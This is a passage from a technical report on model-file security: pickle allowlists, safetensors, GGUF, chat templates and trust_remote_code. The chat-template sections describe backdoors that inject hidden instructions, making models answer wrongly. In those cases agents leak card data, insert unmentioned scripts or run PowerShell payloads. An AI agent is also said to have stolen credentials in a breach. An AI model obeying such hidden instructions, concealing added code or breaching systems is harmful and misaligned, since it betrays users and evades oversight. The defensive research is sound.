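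1. **Tagger** has no `__reduce__` method. PickleBall adds the class to the permitted imports and puts its subclasses and the types of its attributes in the queue. In this case, these are Array and LabelSet.
2. **Array** has a `__reduce__` method, so a pickle will rebuild arrays by calling `rebuild_array`. PickleBall adds this function to both lists and would queue the types of its arguments, but a string needs no callable.
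3. **LabelSet** has no `__reduce__` method, so PickleBall adds it to the permitted imports. Its only attribute is a list of strings.
4. The queue is empty and the analysis ends. Each class can enter the queue only once, so the process also ends when two classes refer to each other.

The resulting lists permit importing Tagger, LabelSet and `rebuild_array`, but calling only `rebuild_array`. A Tagger file with an added call to `print` would violate both lists.

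PyTorch's reader uses a single list for what a pickle may import and what REDUCE may call. PickleBall has separate import and invocation lists, so it can let a pickle import a class without letting REDUCE call it. If a class is only on the import list, a pickle can still create an empty object of that class or store a reference to it. Separate lists limit the damage when the analysis permits too many imports. For the 16 libraries in the study, the import lists had between 767 and 1,816 entries, but the invocation lists had only 61 to 64.

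The loader compares callables by name, so an attacker might try to take a callable that may only be imported and give it the name of one that may also be called. PickleBall prevents this by stopping the BUILD opcode from changing the attributes that hold a callable's name and module.

### Stub objects

A saved object can contain data that its class definition does not mention. For example, a training program may attach its optimiser or the path of an output folder to the model. If PickleBall stopped at every unexpected import, it would reject many benign models because of data that nobody uses after training.

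The loader replaces each unlisted callable with a stub object and continues loading. The stub only stores the callable's name and raises a security error when something calls or accesses it. An attacker can't get around this by replacing one of the model's methods with an unlisted function, because the method would then be a stub and fail on first use.

The drawback is that a program can fail partway through running, after its model seemed to load successfully. Kellas and colleagues tested this risk for the four libraries whose models loaded with stubs by running those models on larger collections of text, speech and images. None of the models used a stub, and all gave the same results as with ordinary loading.

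### Results on benign and malicious models

The main evaluation used 252 benign models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious models. PickleBall loaded 201 of the benign models, while weights-only loading succeeded on 157. Both blocked all 84 malicious models.

| Library | Benign models | Loaded by weights-only loading | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flair (text) | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (speech) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
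| YOLOv5 (images) | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 (images) | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| MeloTTS (speech) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Eleven other libraries | 149 | 149 | 149 |
| Total | 252 | 157 | 201 |

With its default list, weights-only loading opened every model from twelve libraries and none from the other four, so the overall percentages depend heavily on how many models Kellas and colleagues included from each library. Their sample is not representative of pickle files in general, because they chose libraries that define their own model classes, where PickleBall should have an advantage.

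The test for PickleBall was also slightly stricter than the one for weights-only loading. Both required a model to load, but PickleBall's also required it to give the same output on a test input as it did without restrictions. This matters for two MeloTTS models, which loaded under PickleBall but failed in use because the library then read a second pickle with a forbidden call.

The YOLO models, which detect objects in images, account for 44 of PickleBall's 51 failures. Kellas and colleagues attribute these failures to inconsistent names. A policy might permit `yolov5.models.common.Conv` while the file refers to the same class as `models.common.Conv`. Better name matching could solve that. Qin and colleagues, however, say the YOLOv11 models were refused because they rely on customised or potentially harmful callables to rebuild some of their parts. If so, some of these models cannot load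 under any strict list.

The perfect score on malicious models is good evidence of protection against the attacks in circulation. Of the 84 files, 82 came from Hugging Face, where two existing scanners had identified them, and Kellas and colleagues made the other two to evade scanners. The files called functions that no model needs, such as those that run operating-system commands. None of the files appears to be designed to attack a restricted loader, so the test is little evidence of how well either loader would block such an attack.

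PickleBall is fast enough for practical use. It took 9 to 30 seconds to analyse a library, which is necessary only when the library changes, and added a median of 0.42 milliseconds to each load. Preparing the libraries took more work. Five of the 16 needed manual source code changes, each about 10 to 100 lines long, because the analysis software could not handle some Python features.

### What depends on type recovery

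PickleBall's loader will not call a function that is missing from its list of permitted invocations. Kellas and colleagues guarantee that the loader's lists are correct only if the analysis has correctly recovered the types in the source code, meaning what kind of object each attribute can hold. Python programmers don't have to declare types, and a program can add attributes to an object while it runs, so no analysis of the source code can always be correct.

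If the analysis misses a type, the loader creates a stub where a benign model needs a real object, and the model may fail, which users will notice. If the analysis assumes too many types, the lists contain unnecessary callables that an attacker could use, and users probably won't notice.

PickleBall cannot analyze compiled code, which makes up much of PyTorch's own classes. To cover those classes, Kellas and colleagues added PyTorch's weights-only list to PickleBall's own list. A harmful function on PyTorch's list could therefore affect both loaders.

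The method also assumes that the library is trustworthy and that the user knows which of its classes the file should contain. If the class definitions come from the same repository as the model, the attacker can write them and so decide what goes on the lists.

### Harmful combinations of permitted calls

Both loaders let a file call permitted functions in any order and with any arguments. Kellas and colleagues compare this to return-to-libc attacks, in which an intruder who can't add code to a program instead calls functions already in it. They knew of no such attack on either loader but did not rule one out.

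Some indirect evidence suggests that attacking PickleBall or weights-only loading would be hard. Kellas and colleagues discuss earlier research on restricted unpicklers written for purposes other than machine learning. The researchers found general methods of attack, but these worked only if a file could repeatedly look up attributes of permitted objects. Both loaders are designed to prevent this, so an attacker has to search the list of permitted functions by hand for something useful.

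Adding a single function to the list can remove this obstacle. Python's built-in function `getattr` returns any attribute of an object, given the attribute's name. A file that may call it could start from a permitted class and reach functions that the list was meant to exclude. According to Qin and colleagues, some YOLO models need `getattr`, so a user trying to load a harmless model may get a refusal message with instructions to add it.

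Nobody audited Python's old registry of safe callables. Auditing PyTorch's list would be more feasible because it is short enough for people to examine each function, but there are far more possible sequences of calls than functions. Kellas and colleagues propose research into automatically recognising callables that an attacker could use. Without such a tool, anyone who adds a function has to consider what it could do in combination with everything already on the list.

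## Safetensors and other weight files that hold only data

No value in a data-only file identifies code for the loading program to import or call, so nobody has to audit a list of permitted functions. A safetensors file does contain text, such as array names and number-type codes, but the program uses the names only as labels and looks up the codes in a short, fixed list.

A file isn't data-only just because it uses a text format such as JSON. Although JSON can't contain a Python function, it can contain the name of one, and a loader that imports whatever the name refers to has much the same problem as pickle.

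### The safetensors layout

The specification, Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, divides a file into three parts:

1. Eight bytes give the length of the header, as a whole number with its lowest byte first.
2. The header is JSON text. For each array it gives the number type, the shape and two offsets, which mark where the array's bytes begin and end.
3. The rest of the file is one block of bytes with the numbers themselves, row by row.

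The offsets count from the start of the data block, and the second one is the position just after the array's last byte. The header can also have a `__metadata__` entry for free-form notes, whose values must all be strings.

Take a 2-by-2 array named "test" that contains the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 as 32-bit floats. Each number needs 4 bytes, so the data block has 16 bytes and the offsets are 0 and 16. The header is:

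```json
{"test":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}
```

This is 60 characters long. Hugging Face's library pads it with spaces to the next multiple of eight, which is 64. The whole file is therefore 8 + 64 + 16 = 88 bytes. Without the padding, it would be 84 bytes and still valid.

| Bytes in the file | Content |
|---|---|
| 0–7 | The number 64 |
| 8–67 | The JSON text |
| 68–71 | Four spaces |
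| 72–87 | The numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 |

To load the array, a program takes bytes 72 to 87 and treats them as two rows of two numbers.

### What the reader checks

Hugging Face wrote its reader in Rust, a programming language that rules out most memory errors. The source code, docs.rs' *tensor.rs*, contains these checks, all of which come before the program gets any array:

| Check | What it prevents |
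|---|---|
| The header ends within the file | Reading past the end of the file |
| The header has at most 100 million bytes | Tying up the machine with an enormous JSON text |
| The header is valid JSON with the expected fields | Any other kind of content in the header |
| The first array starts at 0, and every other array starts where the previous one ends | Gaps that could hide data, and overlaps that would let a small file fill a lot of memory |
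| The shape and number type require exactly as many bytes as lie between the offsets | An array that claims more numbers than the file contains |
| The last array ends where the file ends | Appended data and incomplete files |

Changing the shape in the example to [2,3] means the array needs 24 bytes, but the offsets cover only 16, so the reader rejects the file. It also rejects a file with a single extra byte at the end. A mismatch between declared and actual sizes was one of the two causes of the memory error in PyTorch's weights-only loading.

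The safetensors reader does not check the numbers in a file, so they may include infinity or the special value "not a number". It also does not enforce one rule in the specification, that the header must begin with an opening brace. The developers have commented out that check in the source code, with a note to add it in a later version.

### The 2023 security audit

*Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) describes a review of the library by the security company Trail of Bits. The research group EleutherAI commissioned the work together with Hugging Face and Stability AI. Two consultants spent a week in March 2023 on the Rust code and its Python interface. They read the code, ran automated tools and tested whether random arrays stayed the same after being saved and loaded.

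They reported ten problems, none of high severity. They did not find a way for a safetensors file to run code. Three problems were of medium severity:

- The reader did not compare the last offset with the length of the file, so anyone could append data. The auditors built files that were valid both as safetensors and as another format, such as a Keras model, which means that two programs could load two different models from one file. They made the PDF of their own report double as a ZIP archive with four examples.
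- The calculation of an array's size could overflow, meaning that a very large result wraps around to a small one. An impossible shape could then pass the size check and crash the program later.
- The tests covered over 87% of the lines in the Rust library, but very few of them used malformed files.

A month later, Dahlgren and colleagues confirmed that Hugging Face had resolved nine of the ten. The overflow detection and the check on the end of the file date from this review. Hugging Face also tried to forbid arrays of size zero but reversed the change because PyTorch and other libraries produce them.

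A finding could be marked "resolved" without a change to the reader. If a header lists the same array name twice, Hugging Face's reader rejects the file, but Python's standard JSON parser keeps the second entry and a popular Go parser uses the first. A scanner and a loader could therefore read different arrays from the same file. Hugging Face addressed this by updating the documentation to forbid duplicate names and acknowledge that some parsers may not comply. The auditors also recommended a binary header instead of JSON, and a signature and version number at the start of the file, but the current format has none of these.

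EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* used the audit's results to argue for wider adoption. That was reasonable, since the format is simple and the auditors rated the library's memory safety as strong. But they examined only one version for one week, and the library has since added number types smaller than a byte, which required the developers to change the size calculation.

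### Governance and adoption

Safetensors has belonged to the PyTorch Foundation since 8 April 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), the foundation's parent organisation, the Linux Foundation, now holds the trademark and the repository, while two Hugging Face developers still lead the daily work. They are working with the PyTorch team so that PyTorch may use safetensors to save models.

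Hugging Face describes safetensors as the default format on its hub, and recent versions of Transformers have dropped the option to save weights as pickle. But much of the early adoption was automatic. Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025) examined 1,032 repositories that were older than the format but had changed in 2024 in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*. They found 418 commits that added safetensors files, 95.7% of which accepted a file from Hugging Face's conversion tool. Almost all the repositories (98.7%) kept their old PyTorch files. Kellas and colleagues found that in March 2025, repositories with only safetensors or GGUF files still had few downloads compared with those that contained pickle.

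Another attraction of safetensors was faster loading, which one developer in the study argued was the point of the format, rather than precaution. Hugging Face says that BLOOM, a large language model, took ten minutes to load on eight graphics processors from ordinary PyTorch files and 45 seconds from safetensors.

### Other files and the fallback to pickle

The Linux Foundation's announcement, *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026), credits the format with preventing arbitrary code execution. This is true of the weight file, but the format has no effect on the configuration files, templates or Python code in the same repository. The Kimi K2.7 Code repository, for example, has Python files beside its safetensors weights. As *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* observes, formats that store only weights shift the problem of trust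 to the source of the model's code.

A loader may also read a different weight file from the one the user expected. Hugging Face documents that `from_pretrained` uses safetensors "if they're available", so whoever publishes the repository decides whether users load safetensors or pickle. bmuskalla (2024) added a similar order to another Hugging Face library, which now looks for a .safetensors file first, then pytorch_model.bin, and raises an error only if both are missing. The contributor deferred the question of whether the library should warn users when it falls back to pytorch_model.bin.

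Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generation, lets the caller rule out the fallback:

```python
from diffusers import DiffusionPipeline
DiffusionPipeline.from_pretrained("some-lab/some-model", use_safetensors=True)
```

With this argument, the call fails if the library can't find safetensors weights. In the forum thread *Can't use safetensors in the tutorial*, a beginner got this error while following the official tutorial. The beginner removed the argument and the model loaded without safetensors, so they asked how to get safetensors back.

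### Converting a pickle checkpoint

Converting a pickle checkpoint to safetensors requires reading the pickle, so the risk moves to the machine that does the conversion. Trail of Bits found that the library's own conversion script called `torch.load` without weights-only mode, so a malicious checkpoint could run code during conversion. The documentation, meanwhile, described the resulting file as safe. The auditors recommended using weights-only mode or removing the script. Hugging Face added a warning and a request for confirmation.

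Hugging Face also runs the conversion as an online service. Its *Diffusers documentation* explains that the service downloads the pickle, converts it and proposes the new file to the repository's owner as a pull request. Users can load the converted file from the pull request before the owner accepts it, so the pickle runs on the service's computers and never reaches theirs. In February 2024, HiddenLayer published research on how a malicious model could hijack the service when it runs there.

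A hijacked converter is worse than one infected laptop because other people use its output. It could write altered weights into the new file, which would still pass every check in the safetensors reader because the reader has no original values to compare them with. Anyone can request a conversion for any public repository, so an owner may receive a file they didn't ask for. Casey and colleagues counted such requests in 35,094 repositories and found owners had accepted 13.9% and left 83.5% open.

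Conversion can also damage a benign model. Casey and colleagues read the 27 pull requests in which people had discussed the result at any length. Some users reported files that crashed on loading or models that performed worse, and one got the output of the original model instead of the fine-tuned one. These complaints come from a small, self-selected group, so they don't show how often conversion fails.

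Safetensors doesn't allow arrays to overlap, which makes it harder to convert networks that keep two layers identical by letting their arrays share storage. The converter must either save a second copy or leave one array out, in which case the loading program has to restore the link.

Users can convert a checkpoint in a sandbox, loading it with `weights_only=True`, and then compare the original and converted models' outputs on the same inputs. Deleting the pickle file afterwards prevents programs from loading it by mistake.

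### GGUF and the bytes after the last array

GGUF is the usual format for running language models on personal computers, with programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes its structure. A file starts with the signature "GGUF", a version number, and the numbers of arrays and metadata entries. The metadata contains the architecture settings, the tokenizer and usually the chat template. The next section lists the type, shape and offset of each array. The weights come last and are usually quantized, which means they are stored with fewer bits per number than in training.

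GGUF is declarative, like safetensors, and has the signature and version number that the auditors wanted for safetensors. But a GGUF file with a chat template contains a program, so it does not quite meet the definition of data-only.

GGUF and safetensors readers also treat extra data differently. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) explains that the common GGUF programs read only the byte ranges given in the file. If someone appends a megabyte after the last array, the model loads and behaves as before, without a warning. The safetensors reader rejects such a file. Appended bytes can't run by themselves, but an attacker can deliver them in a model file and find another way to run them, as one campaign did in November 2026. A tool can detect them without loading the model by comparing the position where the last array ends with the file's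 length.

An attacker can still use a data-only file to exploit bugs in the program that reads it. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) counts six published vulnerabilities that involve memory corruption when a program reads a model file. One of these, CVE-2024-41130, was in a GGUF reader that did not handle a failure to allocate memory for a string.

*The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) reports a test that ran a GGUF reader on altered files more than 12 million times in 24 hours. The test found no memory errors, and no malformed file got as far as setting up a model. The test could cover only some of the possible files, and its results don't apply to appended data, because a reader that never processes those bytes won't reject them.

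### Formats that can carry operations

Several other formats store a description of the model's computation along with its weights, so the recipient doesn't need separate code for the architecture. However, the file then partly determines what the computer does.

| Format | Content besides the arrays | What software does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Safetensors | Names, types, shapes, notes | Locates the arrays |
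| GGUF | Settings, tokenizer, chat template | Configures a built-in architecture and runs the template |
| ONNX | A graph of predefined operators | Computes the graph; external libraries can add operators |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | A graph of TensorFlow operations | Computes the graph, which can include access to files and the network |
| Keras (.keras) | A JSON description of layers, sometimes with Python bytecode | Imports the named classes; runs the bytecode if the user has turned off safe mode |
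| TorchScript | A program for computing the output | Runs the program |

File names do not always distinguish these formats. A TorchScript file and an ordinary PyTorch checkpoint are both zip archives, and Casey and colleagues told them apart by their contents, such as a folder named "code".

Keras shows how hard it is to make an expressive format safe. Its Lambda layers let an author put custom Python into a model, and the default setting, `safe_mode=True`, blocks such code from loading. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* describes three ways around the setting. In CVE-2025-1550, the JSON description could name almost any Python function as a layer, with no need for custom code. Keras 3.9 added an allowlist of modules to prevent this. In CVE-2025-9906, a file could still misuse functions inside the permitted modules, including one that turns safe mode off. No attack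 of this kind is known to have succeeded against PyTorch's weights-only list. The third way was to use Keras's older HDF5 format, for which Keras silently ignored `safe_mode=True` until version 3.11.3.

When the researchers reported the HDF5 problem, Google's security team replied that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary". The Keras developers fixed the problem anyway. The same researchers found three flaws in Skops, a JSON-based format for scikit-learn models that asks users to approve unfamiliar types before loading. In two of them, Skops checked some fields of the JSON text but acted on others, so a user could approve a harmless name while Skops called something else.

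## Chat templates and configuration files that are interpreted

A repository with safetensors weights and no Python files can still contain a program: the chat template, which is written in Jinja. NobodyWho's developers, who make a library for running language models locally, point out that every chat application therefore has to include a Jinja interpreter.

A malicious chat template can use Python to run code on the user's machine if the program that renders it as text uses an unrestricted Jinja engine. In a restricted engine, the template can only produce text, but the model reads that text, and an agent that uses the model may act on it.

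### A three-line template

A template receives the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and some content, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains. The usual roles are user, assistant (the model) and system, which is for directives on how the model should behave. This harmless template puts each message on a line of its own:

```jinja
{%- for message in messages %}
    {{- message['role'] + ': ' + message['content'] + '\n' }}
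{%- endfor %}
```

The first line starts a loop over the messages, the second writes each message's role and content, and the third ends the loop. If the conversation is a single user message, "hello", the output is `user: hello`.

Real templates surround each message with markers that the model learned in training. A model performs much worse with the wrong markers, so users can't simply delete the template. Templates for models that can call tools, such as web search, also have to describe those tools and can be long. The template for Google's Gemma 4 has about 250 lines.

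GGUF files store the chat template as text in their metadata, under the key `tokenizer.chat_template`. Safetensors repositories keep it in a separate file, either `chat_template.jinja` or `tokenizer_config.json`. Once a program has loaded the tokenizer, `print(tokenizer.chat_template)` displays the template without running it.

### Templates that reach Python

Jinja is a Python library, and a template can use the Python objects that a program passes to it. Every Python object has internal attributes that lead to its class, and from there to other classes and functions in the running program. If the engine doesn't restrict access to these attributes, a template can follow them to a function that starts other programs.

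llama-cpp-python, a package for running GGUF models from Python, had this flaw until May 2024. OSV's *CVE-2024-34359* (2024) explains that the package took the template from the model's metadata and rendered it with Jinja's ordinary engine to build each prompt. A GGUF file could therefore run code on the user's machine at the first message, even though its weights were plain numbers. OSV's *GHSA-56xg-wfcc-g829* (2024) rates the severity at 9.6 out of 10. According to Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2024-34359 llama-cpp-python*, the flaw affected versions from 0.2.30 until the fix in 0.2.72.

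Every program that renders templates needs its own protection, so the same kind of flaw can recur in other programs. In 2026 it appeared in SGLang, a program for serving models to many users, as CVE-2026-5760. The security site infosecge advises operators who can't update SGLang to block public access to its reranking function, which sorts documents by relevance.

Configuration files can contain templates as well as values that trigger Python imports. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's July 2026 breach began with a malicious dataset whose loader and configuration ran code on a processing server. From there the intruder, an autonomous AI agent system, collected credentials and entered several internal clusters.

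### What a sandboxed engine removes

Jinja includes a sandboxed engine for templates from untrusted sources. Jinja's *Sandbox* demonstrates it with a function that returns a greeting. A template may call the function, but trying to read its `__code__` attribute, which holds the compiled code, causes an error. By default the sandbox blocks every attribute whose name starts with an underscore, along with others that belong to Python's internals. These attributes are the usual way for a template to get from an ordinary object to the rest of Python.

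These rules form a denylist. A template may call any function that the program passes in unless a developer has marked it as unsafe, so the program should pass in as little as possible. Hugging Face's *Advanced Usage and Customizing Your Chat Templates* lists only two functions that Transformers provides, one that stops with an error message and one that returns the current date and time. Jinja's developers also warn that the sandbox alone is "not a solution for perfect security". For example, a short template can still produce enough text to use up the machine's memory.

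Düzgün notes that C++ programs such as llama.cpp render templates in a restricted engine that doesn't use Python, so attacks that depend on Python objects don't work there.

### Instructions the user never sees

A template needs only conditions and text to insert hidden instructions. Every Jinja engine has to support these, so a sandbox doesn't prevent the attack. For instance, a few more lines in the template above could add the system message "Answer in French" whenever the user's message contains "hello". The user would see the French reply but not the instruction.

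In July 2025, Pillar Security described hidden instructions in GGUF templates. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues then measured the effect of such instructions in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*. *BadTemplate* (2026) applies the same method to models that classify text.

Fogel and colleagues define an altered template T′ from the original template T, a trigger phrase τ and an instruction π. For a conversation m:

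- T′(m) = π followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains τ
- T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

The instruction comes before everything else, including any system message from the application's developer. If the user never types the trigger phrase, both templates produce identical text. The change takes fewer than ten lines of Jinja and does not alter the weights.

### Results on 18 models

Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They asked each model 500 factual questions for each combination of template (original or altered) and trigger (present or absent). The trigger was "please answer precisely", which an honest user might well type. The hidden instruction told the model to give plausible but incorrect answers.

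Together, the altered template and the trigger phrase reduced average accuracy from 90% to 15%. Either one alone made little difference. Accuracy fell to 0.2% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but only to 68% for the smallest Qwen3 model. The wrong answers were fluent. One model wrote that Nikola Tesla's father wanted him to become a doctor, but his father wanted him to become a priest.

In a second test, the trigger was "include references if relevant" and the instruction in the template was to include a particular web address. No model included the address without the trigger. With the trigger, the models included it in about 90% of answers when told to use a visible link, 81% when told to use a hidden comment and roughly two thirds when told to use an encoded form.

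In the Llama family, the rate for visible links rose with model size, from 39% for the smallest to 100% for the largest. Fogel and colleagues argue that a model that follows instructions more faithfully also does so when the instructions are hidden. Their data are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it.

The tests covered four inference engines (programs that run a model): llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Only three of the 18 models ran on all four. For those three, results on the other engines differed from those on llama.cpp by less than five percentage points on average. A small difference is expected because each engine renders the same template before running the model.

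### Agents that act on hidden instructions

An agent can act on an instruction hidden in a chat template. Fogel and colleagues connected a model with an altered template to browser-use, an agent that operates a web browser. Wording from a payment form triggered the hidden instruction, so the user didn't have to type a particular phrase. In all four trials that reached the form, the agent sent made-up card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as usual. In three trials with tasks that involved no payment, it sent nothing.

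They also tried OpenHands, an agent that writes software. When the user asked it to make a web application "production ready", the agent improved the application but also added a script from an outside address, and it did not mention the script in its explanation.

A broader test consisted of 3,868 runs across two collections of agent tasks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench. The table shows how often the agent followed the hidden instruction. The runs without the trigger also used the altered template.

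| Model | AgentDojo, with trigger | Agent Security Bench, without trigger | Agent Security Bench, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 60.9% | 3.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.9% | 15.0% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.2% | 7.0% | 15.8% |

On AgentDojo, the rate without the trigger never exceeded 0.8%.

In about 46% of the AgentDojo runs where the attack failed, Qwen3-8B's reasoning covered only the user's task and missed the attack's instruction. In another 28%, the model reached its token limit while still reasoning. Its low figures therefore do not mean that it recognised the attack. The comparison with the other two models is also uneven, because the instruction they received already included the details of the tool call.

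Existing defences against prompt injection (hostile instructions in text an agent reads) gave little protection. They mark off or restrict untrusted content such as emails and web pages, but the template adds its instruction as a system message. One defence cut the attack's success rate for Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but the agent then failed all its legitimate tasks.

### Five malicious models on Hugging Face

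On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. The models had been downloaded 2,428 times by the following day. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) adds that the scan examined 572,184 chat templates without running them.

Both accounts advertised their models as uncensored, meaning with their safety restrictions removed. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the hub had more than 6,500 such models in July. Many come from someone other than the original developer, so their users are accustomed to trusting strangers' files.

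The account Mir2k published two models with a Windows program appended after the weights, in a part of the file that GGUF parsers don't read. The program was a remote-access trojan, which lets an attacker control a computer, and could also steal saved passwords. According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), Mir2k uploaded the files with harmless templates on 22 and 24 November, then replaced the templates on 26 November. The new templates contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a line for PowerShell, a Windows command tool. If a user ran that line, it extracted the program from the model file and started it.

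A user who had pinned the model to an earlier commit hash would have kept the harmless template, but also the hidden program.

The account timdedid targeted agents instead. It published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model. If the user's message contained the words "What is", the model's template inserted a fake system directive for any agent with PowerShell access to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The attack could work only if the model followed the directive and the agent had permission to run the command. Düzgün could not obtain the script, so its purpose is unknown.

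Nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected. The figure of more than 2,400 victims in the title of Düzgün's article counts downloads, and one person can download a model several times. Loading one of the files did not start the attacker's program. Mir2k's models account for 1,946 of the downloads, and copies from before 26 November had no instruction to print the command.

The count of five also comes from one researcher's scan, which finds only what matches its rules, so there may have been others. KIberblick checked part of the result and found that a model still available from Ollama's library on 29 November had the same hash as one of the malicious files. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by then.

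### Checking a template before use

Fogel and colleagues told Hugging Face and the developers of LM Studio about the problem in June 2025. Hugging Face replied that the behaviour was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download.

Users can at least read a template, which they can't do with weights. Fogel and colleagues recommend extracting it from the downloaded file and comparing it with the original developer's template. Checking the downloaded file matters because Pillar Security found that an attacker can make a repository display a clean template online while the download contains a different one. Some engines also let users replace the template in the model file with a reviewed one.

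A difference between two templates does not prove an attack, because companies add their own system messages and other publishers adapt templates for particular software. According to the description of one comparison tool on PyPI, Python's package index, even the template in Qwen's own GGUF release of a Qwen2.5 model differs from the one in Qwen's source repository. The tool could not compare 215 other repositories, of which 71 listed no original model and 59 listed one that no longer exists on the hub.

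Reviewing templates centrally would avoid some of this work. In April 2026, about 180,000 GGUF repositories on Hugging Face contained only 3,130 distinct templates, according to Fogel and colleagues. A hub could have people read each of these once and then flag any new template.

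## Python code shipped in model repositories and the trust_remote_code flag

When Transformers has no class for a new architecture, config.json alone can't describe the architecture, so the author uploads Python files with the model. Hugging Face's *Sharing custom models* presents this as a way to let anyone use such a model.

The repository of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, has a file called configuration_deepseek.py. Siddiq and colleagues use DeepSeek-R1 as their example of a model that people load with `trust_remote_code=True`. Transformers has since added built-in classes for this architecture under the name deepseek_v3, so users of a current version no longer need the repository's code. More specialised models may never get built-in classes. On ModelScope, a Chinese hub, most models with custom code are for scientific and other specialist uses, whereas on Hugging Face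 64.4% of models with custom code generate text.

### How auto_map leads to an import

The field `auto_map` in config.json tells Transformers which classes to take from the repository's Python files. Hugging Face's *Customizing models* explains how authors add it when they save a model. Suppose the repository some-lab/hello-model has this configuration:

```json
{
  "model_type": "hello",
  "auto_map": {
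    "AutoConfig": "hello.HelloConfig",
    "AutoModel": "hello.HelloModel"
  }
}
```

It also contains the file hello.py:

```python
from transformers import PreTrainedConfig, PreTrainedModel

print("hello")

class HelloConfig(PreTrainedConfig):
    model_type = "hello"

class HelloModel(PreTrainedModel):
    config_class = HelloConfig
```

A user calls `AutoModel.from_pretrained("some-lab/hello-model", trust_remote_code=True)`. According to the library's source code, which Hugging Face publishes, the following happens for the first entry:

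1. **Split the name.** `hello.HelloConfig` becomes the file hello.py and the class HelloConfig.
2. **Download the file**, or take it from the cache if it is already there.
3. **Check the dependencies.** The library reads the import lines in hello.py without executing the file, then tries to import each outside package they mention. If one is missing, it stops with an error.
4. **Copy the file to a second cache.** This cache holds only Python modules, in folders named after the repository and the commit hash. The library also fetches any other repository files that hello.py imports, and the files that those import in turn.
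5. **Execute hello.py from top to bottom.** The word "hello" appears on the screen.
6. **Look up HelloConfig** in the finished module and return it.

The `print` statement runs before the library looks for the class, builds the model or reads any weights. The user would see "hello" and then an error if the author had misspelled the class name in config.json or if the repository had no weights. When the library later needs HelloModel, it finds the unchanged module in memory and doesn't execute the file again.

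The dependency check is there for convenience, not safety. When packages are missing, its error message suggests a `pip install` command using the package names in the author's file. A user who runs the command installs the author's choice of packages from outside the repository, and those packages can run their own code.

### What the caller agrees to

Setting `trust_remote_code=True` lets the library run every statement in the imported files, not only the class definitions, with all the permissions of the loading process.

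Setting `trust_remote_code=True` doesn't specify a repository, a file or a version. If `auto_map` refers to code in another repository, the setting covers that code too. The library requires the same consent for custom code loaded from a local folder, including a saved copy of the repository.

The documentation lists False as the default for trust_remote_code, but Hugging Face's source code also handles calls that leave the flag unset. If Transformers has its own class for the model, it uses that class and sets the flag to False. If only the repository has one, the library displays a link to the code and the prompt "Do you wish to run the custom code?" Pressing Enter means no. The user has 15 seconds to answer, which is too short to read the roughly 5,000 lines of Python in the Kimi repository.

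If the prompt times out, the call fails with an error message that includes an instruction to pass `trust_remote_code=True`. Computers without the necessary timer function show this error immediately. The prompt also includes a note that passing this argument avoids future prompts.

Setting the flag in advance has two less obvious drawbacks. The caller doesn't see the confirmation prompt, which would have named any other repository the code came from. The library also no longer defaults to its own class, so a repository labeled as an ordinary Llama model can replace the built-in code with its own.

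The flag governs only the imports that the library makes, and bugs have let repository code run without consent even there. Mascellino (2026) reported three such bugs in Diffusers in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*. The flag has no effect on a script the user starts by hand. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes an imitation of an OpenAI release with a nearly identical model card and a file called loader.py. Users who ran this file on Windows got a program that steals passwords and other data. The repository had over 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it.

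### Pinning the code to a commit

The commit hash that Hugging Face recommends for custom models goes into the `revision` argument:

```python
model = AutoModel.from_pretrained(
    "some-lab/hello-model",
    trust_remote_code=True,
    revision="ed94a7c6247d8aedce4647f00f20de6875b5b292",
)
```

Setting `revision` to a commit hash fixes the configuration, weights and code if they are all in the same repository. An entry in `auto_map` can also point to a file in another repository, as in `other-lab/shared-code--hello.HelloModel`, which lets several models share one copy of the code. The `revision` argument does not apply to that second repository, so the caller needs a separate argument, `code_revision`, which the model-serving program vLLM also accepts.

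| Location of the code | `revision` | `code_revision` | Code that runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same repository | Not set | Not set | Latest version on the main branch |
| Same repository | Commit A | Not set | Version at commit A |
| Another repository | Commit A | Not set | Latest version on the other repository's main branch |
| Another repository | Commit A | Commit B | Version at commit B of the other repository |

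In the third case, the owner of the other repository can change the code at any time, even though the user has pinned the model and may reasonably believe that its code can't change. The user can check for this by looking for a double hyphen (`--`) in the `auto_map` entries of config.json.

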